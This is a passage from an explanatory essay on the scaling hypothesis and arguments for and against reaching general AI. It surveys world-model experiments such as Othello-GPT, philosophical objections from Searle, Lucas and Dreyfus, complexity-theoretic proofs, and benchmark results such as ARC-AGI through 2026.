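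The argument is weakest on how much closer a network can get to the ideal predictor with a feasible amount of computation. No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will print something later or run forever. Algorithms can approximate AIXI, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing computation for each small gain. Language models are trained differently, by adjusting the parameters of one network a little at a time. The guarantees for the ideal predictor therefore don't show what a real network will still lack after a given amount of training. AIXI also never stops learning, so Genewein and colleagues compare it with a whole training method rather than a finished model with fixed parameters.

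In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents an informal version of the compression argument as a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The believer argues that predicting the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* requires understanding evolution from the gene's point of view. The sceptic answers that having a compressed explanation is different from being able to find one. Plato was intelligent without knowing modern physics, and people who learn relativity don't gain Einstein's ability to discover it. If gradient descent did the compressing, the trained model might contain a great deal of understanding but be unable to produce more.

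Training a network to predict text can also teach it to infer. A network that reads many kinds of text predicts better if it can work out from the first few lines what sort of document it is reading and which rules apply. Training therefore favours networks that learn from the text in front of them, even though their parameters stay fixed while they read. Only tests can show how well they do this with unfamiliar material.

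### Models of the world inside networks

The believer's argument assumes that good prediction requires a model of whatever produced the data, but a network might instead predict well by memorising surface correlations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) compared the two explanations using Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs on a grid of 64 squares. They trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move represented by a token for one square. The network was not given the rules, the board or any information about which squares were next to each other.

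After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

The team then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to identify from the network's internal activity whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% with the same method on an untrained network. This showed that the network contained information about the board, but not that it used the information. To test that, the team altered the internal activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then checked whether the network's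 predicted moves suited the altered board.

They did, even for positions that no legal game could reach. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later presented a simpler way to alter the network's representation of the board. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and adding one list of numbers to its activity at each layer is enough to flip a disc. Measured against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.72 errors without intervention, 0.12 with Li's method and 0.10 with the simpler one. Late in the game, however, the network often identified the legal moves before it had worked out the whole board, so it probably relies on shortcuts as well.

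Othello-GPT shows that prediction alone can produce a usable model of something that never appears in the data. But Othello has a small board and exact rules, and the network was trained on millions of games, so the experiment can't show that prediction always has this effect.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a more general result, though it concerns agents pursuing goals instead of networks predicting text. They considered an agent that can see its whole environment and receives goals such as reaching one state and then another. Suppose that, for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Then an outsider can work out how the environment behaves just from the agent's choices, with an error of at most:

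|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate drawn from the agent's choices. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11-step goals, and at most 0.07 for 101-step goals. In the proof, the agent faces a series of either-or goals. Its choices reveal its model in much the same way that a gambler reveals roughly what he thinks of a coin if he will bet on more than 40 heads in 100 tosses, but not on more than 60.

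The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, because they can do their task perfectly without containing any such model. Richens and colleagues also point out that their proof shows that the information is in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof covers only fully visible environments, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result extends to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

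The theorem shows that a generally capable agent must have a world model, but this does not establish the scaling hypothesis, because training on prediction might still fail to produce such an agent. Richens and colleagues also conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder.

A network can also predict well without learning the underlying model that people expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to give the gravitational force on each planet, to test whether it would use Newton's law, under which the force depends on the two masses and the square of the distance between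 them. Its answers were poor, and a program that searched for formulas to describe them found a different, nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to the answers of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues got similar results with Othello. Networks that they retrained to reproduce the board often got it wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right ones. The networks had kept about as much information about the board as was needed to predict the next move. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, since a probe tests whether information is present, while they tested whether a network relies on it when learning something new. Pretraining still improved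 the same network's accuracy at telling which colour had more discs, from 75% to 96%.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure with planets to the way Vafa's team had presented the data. Vafa's team had sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, it represented space only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added some random noise during training to make it robust. When given 100 past positions, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When it was given only two, its internal activity matched the gravitational force almost exactly.

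The ellipse-fitting network was the better predictor. An ellipse also correctly describes a planet's orbit, and Vafa's team had produced their data by solving Kepler's equation. So the network had found a model that suited its task, though it was little use for calculating forces. A wider range of data, with falling objects and tides as well as orbits, might make Newton's law the more economical explanation, but neither team tested that. Liu and colleagues tried the remedy, a two-position window, because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. In their tests on tokenised data, using fewer bins improved the network's map of space far more than enlarging its internal representations.

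### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Others argue from the history of AI. AlphaZero is one of several cases that fit the bitter lesson, which Richard Sutton drew from decades of research in a 2019 essay of that name. An essay on the economics site Econlib describes some of these cases. In chess, search on specialised hardware beat programs built around expert knowledge. In language, large networks such as GPT-3 replaced systems based on linguistic rules, and in vision, networks that learned from images replaced hand-designed ways of detecting edges and shapes. If the pattern continues, general methods should eventually give machines the abilities they still lack.

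Genewein and colleagues reply that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, even chess. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead five moves for each player means examining nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ lines of play. A standard method for skipping lines that can't change the decision reduces this to about 100 million at best. Chess programs improved through such methods and learned estimates of which positions are worth examining, as well as through faster computers.

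Sutton's supporters can accept this, because calling for better learning algorithms does not refute the bitter lesson, as Brent Buckner pointed out in a comment on the Econlib essay. But Sutton's claim differs from the scaling hypothesis, which is true only if the known methods are enough. Sutton favours general methods, including ones nobody has invented yet, over built-in knowledge, and he has since criticised language models himself.

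The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made that stronger case in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and nearly the same design, yet it could perform new tasks given a few examples in its prompt. Gwern argued that a network learns easy patterns first, such as spelling and grammar. After that, it can reduce its loss further only by learning harder things, such as keeping track of what each character in a story knows. On this view, the last small reductions in loss bring the most valuable abilities.

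It's a plausible account of why a dull task could produce interesting abilities, but a model that has learned grammar can reduce its loss by memorising an enormous number of rare names and minor facts, as well as by learning to reason. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher but did worse in college mathematics and formal logic, so hard abilities don't always improve as the loss falls.

Evidence since then has mostly supported the believers. In December 2023, Patel's sceptic could point out that GPT-4 solved only 1.7% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities. Genewein and colleagues now say that AI can, at high cost, translate a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The sceptic also estimated that a model would need 10³⁵ FLOP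 of training to write a convincing scientific paper, far more than any training run has used. AI systems have since produced mathematical manuscripts, which aren't quite the same test but suggest that the estimate was much too high.

Those gains came partly from reinforcement learning and from letting models work longer, not just from larger versions of GPT-3. They suggest that more computation keeps helping while researchers improve the methods, but they are weaker evidence that the methods of 2020 were enough. Patel's own bet allowed for such improvements. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that language models and anything like them would fail.

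### Comparison with the brain

The scaling hypothesis would be doubtful if the brain needed far more computation than any training run provides. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's performance. One method multiplied the number of signals crossing the brain's synapses, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second, by 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) per signal, giving a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and gave a chance of under 10% that more than 10²¹ is required.

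Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty. Chinchilla's training took 6 × 10²³ operations. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the brain's total would be 10²⁶. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. The brain's total would be well beyond the largest training runs only if its rate were far above Carlsmith's main range. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, for example, the total would be 10³⁰.

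So current models probably don't fall short of human intelligence for lack of raw computation. But Carlsmith was estimating what hardware could do with the right software, and he warned that the software might be very hard to create. The comparison also leaves out evolution, because it starts at birth. Patel's believer describes the genome as a compressed record of hundreds of millions of years of learning. The genome is far too small to list the strength of every connection in the brain, but it can specify a layout and learning rules that work well from the beginning.

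Counting operations also doesn't measure how much a system learns from each experience. Patel's sceptic estimates that GPT-4's training data was equivalent to 20,000 years of human input, and people learn to reason from a tiny fraction of that. The believer replies that much of the text was irrelevant to reasoning and that children benefit from evolution. That may explain the difference, but it also implies that today's training lacks something that evolution supplied.

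Biology also offers some support for scaling. According to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose work Patel cites, the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Scale may therefore explain much of human intelligence. Rodent brains gain far fewer neurons as they grow. Greater size seems to have helped primates because their brains already had a design that scaled well. Counting operations can't establish whether today's networks have such a design.

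## Arguments that no amount of computation would be enough

Some philosophers, logicians and cognitive scientists think that no design could supply whatever today's networks still lack, either because of what a computer is or because of what training would have to achieve. The philosopher John Searle accepted that a program might answer questions as well as a person, and denied only that it would understand them. Others deny that any machine could perform that well.

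### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program with general information about restaurants could answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger, although the story didn't mention this. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI claimed that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) tried to show that no program could understand a story just by running.

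Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the first batch contains background information, the second a story and the third questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. The rules are the program, and he follows them as a computer would. Even if the rules became so good that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, he would still understand no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it would have nothing that he lacked.

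According to the systems reply, Searle is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the symbols and his scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that he memorised everything and worked outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know the story was about a hamburger. If someone insisted that a separate subsystem in his head understood Chinese, he would answer that it knew only which squiggle to write after which. He added that his stomach also processes information in some sense, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

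The systems reply survives this better than Searle allowed. He assumed that he would notice any understanding that went on in his head, but defenders of the reply dispute that. Unlike the system in the room, a stomach can't answer questions about a story. His intuition also depends on picturing a manageable pile of rules. A model of Chinchilla's size performs about 140 billion operations for each token, so a man doing one a second would need more than 4,000 years to produce one token. Nobody has experience of such a process that would reveal whether it understands. These objections weaken Searle's argument, but they don't show that the system understands Chinese.

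In the robot reply, the program runs inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal links to real things. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols, and that he would move the robot's arms without knowing it. Others proposed simulating every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves on water pipes arranged like the neurons, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's physical powers that produce understanding. He didn't identify those powers, so nobody can check whether a computer has them.

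Searle held that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. He also assumed from the start that the answers from the Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's. Even if he was right about understanding, it doesn't follow that a program will fail at law, physics or AI research.

### Gödel's theorem and human minds

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. For any such system, he showed how to construct a formula G that means "G cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore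 cannot prove G, so G is true.

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas applied this result to minds. He argued that every machine is a formal system in physical form, and that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine can't prove but people can see to be true. He concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and it underlies his proposal that the brain involves new physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if the argument were sound, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a person, even in principle.

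The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960, before Lucas's article appeared, that people can see that G is true only if they know that the system is consistent. Otherwise, they know only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. Nobody could confirm that a machine as complicated as a human mathematician is consistent just by watching it behave sensibly for a while. Nor do people know that their own mathematical beliefs are consistent. Krajewski (2020) rejects the arguments of Lucas and Penrose but accepts that Gödel's theorems imply that we can't prove our own consistency.

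Lucas answered that human contradictions are slips, which people correct once they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent system would prove anything. But someone who is willing to correct mistakes can still hold inconsistent basic principles. The logician Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from principles he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Frege hadn't been careless, and he found no satisfactory repair. A machine could also revise its principles when it found a contradiction, so this habit doesn't distinguish people from machines.

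Lucas's argument also assumes that a machine reaches mathematical conclusions by the same rules it runs on. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* points out that the physical process that leads people to see that G is true could itself be formal without resembling a proof of G. A language model's arithmetic follows exact rules, but its sentences include guesses and mistakes. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent the model from printing the informal argument for G and agreeing with the conclusion, much as a person does.

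### Symbols and the things they stand for

Searle's man can connect Chinese symbols only to other Chinese symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. Harnad thought that some symbols must get their meaning from the ability to recognise things by their sensory features. Combinations of these symbols could then define others. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn from a description what a zebra is. He suggested that a machine might use neural networks to learn the basic categories, and so acquire the connection between symbols and things that Searle's man lacks.

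Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar idea to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually takes the place of one islander. It manages small talk well, though it has never seen anything the messages describe. Then the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon from sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus couldn't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning.

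One reply is that text contains more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. People write about real things, so patterns in their words partly follow patterns in those things. Othello-GPT, trained only on lists of moves, learned to track the state of the game board. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, responds to Bender and Koller by citing the history of physics as evidence on whether a learning machine with suitable built-in preferences could learn to predict physical processes. The octopus also read only two people's messages, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous number of descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons.

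However, structure alone doesn't settle what the symbols refer to. A mirror image of the Othello board, with the labels of the squares moved to match, would fit the same lists of moves. Multimodal training, which combines text with images or sound, supplies some of the links between symbols and what they refer to. A model trained on captioned photographs can connect "zebra" with pictures of zebras, which is close to what Harnad wanted. Searle would say the pictures are only more symbols, as he said of the input from the robot's camera. But Bender and Koller restricted their claim to training on form alone, and accepted that other kinds of data could teach some meaning.

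They also argued that a model trained on Java code, without ever seeing the code run, couldn't learn to work out what a program would output. Reinforcement learning now uses code that a computer runs, so the objection applies only to a way of training that leading developers no longer rely on alone.

### Bodies and skilled coping

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligence depends on having a body and living a life with it. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he held that people mostly don't handle everyday situations by applying rules to facts. An experienced driver sees when to slow down without working it out. People also notice which facts matter because they have needs and purposes. A programmer who tries to write all this down needs further rules for when each rule applies, then more rules for applying those, without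 end.

Dreyfus was writing about programs made of explicit rules, and the history of AI has largely supported him on those. His objection only partly applies to trained networks, because they learn from examples rather than from rules someone has written down. He addressed networks in the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, arguing that one would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body. Many different rules fit any set of examples, and he thought people choose the same ones because they live similar lives.

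Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill that they think underlies all other thinking. But training doesn't always need a record of the skill. A robot can learn to balance by trial and error if the training program rewards it for staying upright, even if nobody can describe how people balance.

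It is harder to tell how much abstract thought depends on practical skill. People paralysed from birth can reason well, so abstract thought can't depend on walking or using tools. But they still have living bodies that feel hunger and pain, and Dreyfus could say that these are what matter. He gave a good reason to expect a machine without a body to judge some situations differently from people, but he didn't show that it would judge most of them badly.

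### A proof that learning human behaviour is infeasible

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation. They claim to prove that nobody could produce humanlike or human-level AI by machine learning in practice, because the amount of computation would be astronomical.

Their proof is about a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them, with no errors or bias in the data. She may use any training method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. She needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program A, within a size limit K, that meets this condition:

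Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are humanlike, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. The program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), which can shrink as n grows, but no faster than a fixed power of 1/n, such as 1/n³.

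The proof relies on an earlier result by Shuichi Hirahara about a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives sample questions with their yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either a small, efficient program answers every question correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. Hirahara proved that finding out which is true is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. His result assumes, as nearly all computer scientists do, that the standard hard problems really are hard. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient training method, she could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program scored above chance, she would know that a perfect program exists. She would then have solved an intractable problem, so no such training method can exist.

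Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems humanlike until someone tests it rigorously. They argue that training separate abilities and combining them wouldn't help, because an efficient way to do that would also solve the intractable problem.

Guerzhoy objects that the proof uses "the distribution of data" in two senses. In the description of Dr Ingenia's task, the data shows how people behave. In the proof, it can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one designed to be impossible to learn. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn from every such source, which leaves open whether one could learn from human behaviour. Similarly, a type of logic puzzle can be intractable in general even though many individual puzzles of that type are easy.

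To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning those labels is infeasible, but neural networks have been learning them since 2012. The proof would even apply to sorting pictures into bright and dark. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a training method can favour that kind of structure, as image networks do with photographs.

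Defenders could try to repair the proof by finding something people do that can't be learned, such as following complicated procedures, including those used in encryption. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for these, and that learning may be much easier if the data includes the written steps. A model can't predict a coded message without the secret key, but neither could another person. He claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that he has proved it learnable.

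The low standard for success also makes their conclusion hard to believe. Chinchilla typically gives the token that a person wrote next a probability thousands of times higher than a uniform guess over its vocabulary would. The proof is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so one success doesn't refute it. But for the same reason, the proof doesn't establish that the computation required is already infeasible at the complexity of ordinary human life.

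### The claim that the world is too irregular to learn

Landgrebe and Smith defend the broadest objection, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. As materialists, they accept that thinking is a physical process. But they argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems that nobody can model adequately, and that a computer can only run models. They object to proposals to simulate a brain on the grounds that nobody could measure the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles.

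Their formal argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, one run that goes on long enough has the same average as many separate runs. In their example of a non-ergodic process, a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over many gamblers grows by 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5%. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with $100 each have about $13,000 on average, but a lucky few hold nearly all the money, and the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

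A low error in training guarantees good performance later only if the later data comes from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because it is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations unlike earlier ones. They conclude that good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

But a system may succeed without a guarantee, and non-ergodic behaviour can be learnable. The gambler's fortune is non-ergodic, yet anyone who watches enough rounds can learn the rule and predict that most players will lose. Landgrebe and Smith say that this example is too simple to represent real complex systems, which may have no such stable rule. They would then need to show that the parts of life that call for intelligence have no stable patterns at all, which the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't show.

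Landgrebe and Smith also grant that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. Brains are physical, and they too learn from a limited past, so an unpredictable world doesn't by itself make intelligence impossible. Their argument needs a further reason why training could never produce this ability. They predict that machines won't cope with sequences of tokens that are missing from their training data. Othello-GPT has already coped with such sequences in a small way, in games with an opening move left out of its training, though Othello, unlike ordinary life, has fixed rules.

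*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) describes neural networks as static function approximators and concludes that AGI can't emerge from them "regardless of scale". But a fixed function can still learn if its input includes what has happened so far. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, for example, is a fixed procedure that adapts to any computable source of data. Frozen parameters may seriously limit learning in practice, but they don't make it impossible in principle.

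### What the objections would rule out

If Searle's objection is sound, running the right program isn't enough for understanding, and perhaps not for consciousness either. But the objection wouldn't rule out AGI by any definition based on performance, or an intelligence explosion, because a program could design better chips without understanding them. Harnad's problem also concerns meaning, and a machine with the right senses could overcome it. Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment raises doubts about performance as well, but only for systems trained on the form of language alone.

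The Gödel argument is about performance, but only on a very narrow task. A machine could do most cognitive tasks as well as a typical person without proving its own Gödel formula, and almost no job requires such a proof. Dreyfus's objection would affect a much wider range of work, wherever good judgement depends on sharing human needs. Giving the machine a humanlike body might answer that objection.

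Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no feasible machine learning method can reach human-level performance, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine can. These are the only two objections here that would settle the question of AGI if correct, and they share a weakness. The first shows that no training method works on every possible source of data, and the second that no guarantee covers every possible future, but people became generally intelligent without such a method or guarantee.

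## What trained systems are said to lack, and what tests show

Many critics of today's AI accept that a machine could be generally intelligent, but argue that current training leaves out some particular ability that more of the same training won't supply. They most often cite solving unfamiliar problems, learning quickly and remembering the result, forming new concepts, and doing long, loosely defined work. Tests can provide evidence for or against each of these claims, and later results have weakened some of them.

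### Solving unfamiliar problems

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that practice on similar tasks would help as little as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to colour every enclosed area yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, keeps some puzzles secret.

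Language models did badly for years on the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found a similar weakness on other abstract tasks. The models understood the instructions but failed to recognise patterns they hadn't seen before, and the paper suggested that networks trained only to predict text lack something basic. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation per puzzle. *Semantic Deception* (2025) attributes o3's success mainly to trying an enormous number of possible answers.

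Chollet and his colleagues have since released two harder versions.

| Version | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several rules that interact | Under 5% (all systems at launch) | About 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
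| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn to play unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

In ARC-AGI-3's games, a system has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many games it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July 2026, four months after the benchmark launched.

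ARC Prize published both scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. They come from different harnesses, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and controls how much of the history it receives. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which doesn't favour any developer, and 99.9% on one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing a long history. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models. But the same model produced both scores, so much of what Astra lacked on the standard harness was a good way to keep track of what it had already seen.

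ARC Prize gives the human score on ARC-AGI-3 as 100%. On ARC-AGI-2, a human score of 100% meant that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, and individual participants did worse. A model could therefore match a typical person before it reached 100%.

Models took about five years to do well on the first version, under a year on the second and less than six months on the third. These results make it hard to maintain that trained networks can't handle unfamiliar puzzles. But once a format is public, developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles or games to train on, and outsiders rarely know how much of this they have done. A high score after such training would be open to Chollet's original objection. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

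### Learning from few examples, and remembering

The November 2025 essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* illustrates the argument from slow learning with StarCraft II, a fast strategy video game. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first imitated human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The essay argues that more data can't make up for this, because few recordings exist of many skills, such as psychotherapy or private negotiation, and because circumstances change. For example, top players may have learned to beat AlphaStar by facing it repeatedly, while AlphaStar's parameters stayed fixed.

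*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) reports one explanation for why language models need so much more data than people: brains form compact general ideas, while language models mostly store a huge number of special cases.

These comparisons count everything a network needed to learn from scratch. A language model that has finished pretraining can pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt. ARC-AGI puzzles require this, since each one gives only a few pairs of grids. Current systems can therefore now learn from little data, but only after training on an enormous amount, and they lose what they learned from the prompt when the conversation ends unless software saves it.

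Several well-known researchers consider this lack of lasting learning a basic fault. Sutton, whose bitter lesson people often cite in support of scaling, told Patel in September 2025 that language models only imitate what people write. He argued that they have no goal in the world, so nothing that happens to them can show that they were wrong. He wants agents that learn from the results of their own actions for as long as they run. A month later, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, partly because nobody could tell a model something and expect it to remember.

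Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do. He thought the years of easy gains from scaling were giving way to years of research, and guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away. All three interviews took place before the models of 2026 came out, so they don't cover those models.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to the French magazine *Alliancy*. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and he works on networks that learn to predict how the world changes. That same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that neural networks fail on cases far from their training data, disputed that Astra was AGI.

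The critics disagree on the remedy. Sutton and LeCun think language models are the wrong starting point, while Karpathy expects researchers to add the missing parts to these models one by one.

The main technical obstacle to continual learning is that training a network on something new tends to damage what it already knows. Shenfeld and colleagues reported a partial remedy in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026). They give a model a demonstration of a new skill in its prompt, which temporarily makes it better at the task. To make the improvement last, they then train the same model to produce the answers it would have given with the demonstration, but without showing it the demonstration. Because the model learns from its own outputs, it changes less than it would by copying someone else's. It learned several skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, though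 this is still far short of months of learning on the job.

Developers can also let the model write notes instead of changing its parameters. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that good record-keeping can help a lot. Notes work best for facts and decisions, and less well for skills that people acquire through practice and can't easily put into words. Sutton's kind of learning would provide those skills.

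### Forming new concepts

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes abstraction as turning a recurring structure into a new building block for thought. One way to measure this is by how much shorter a description becomes. If a pattern of 20 symbols occurs 50 times in some data, writing it out every time takes 1,000 symbols. Giving it a one-symbol name takes only 71, with 21 for the definition and 50 for the uses. But the paper adds, following Immanuel Kant, that a new concept can also make possible thoughts that nobody could have had before, which this measure doesn't capture.

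Genewein and colleagues list an "abstraction barrier" among the possible obstacles to further progress. A network trained on human writing may inherit human concepts and combine them in new ways, but be unable to create its own. Their co-author Alexander Lerchner has argued elsewhere that computational systems often presuppose the abstractions that people credit them with producing.

*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) describes a direct test in which Zeng and colleagues examined whether a GPT-2 model trained on language could come up with the idea of zero. It couldn't, but it learned the idea quickly from a few examples. The paper leaves the wider question open and suggests that the ability might need new network designs instead of more scale. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about today's models. By contrast, *LLMs are not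 stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks similar to invented languages to argue that statistical learning can give rise to increasingly abstract behaviour.

Mathematics offers a harder test than zero, because its open problems have resisted people who were free to invent any concept they liked.

### The mathematical results of 2026

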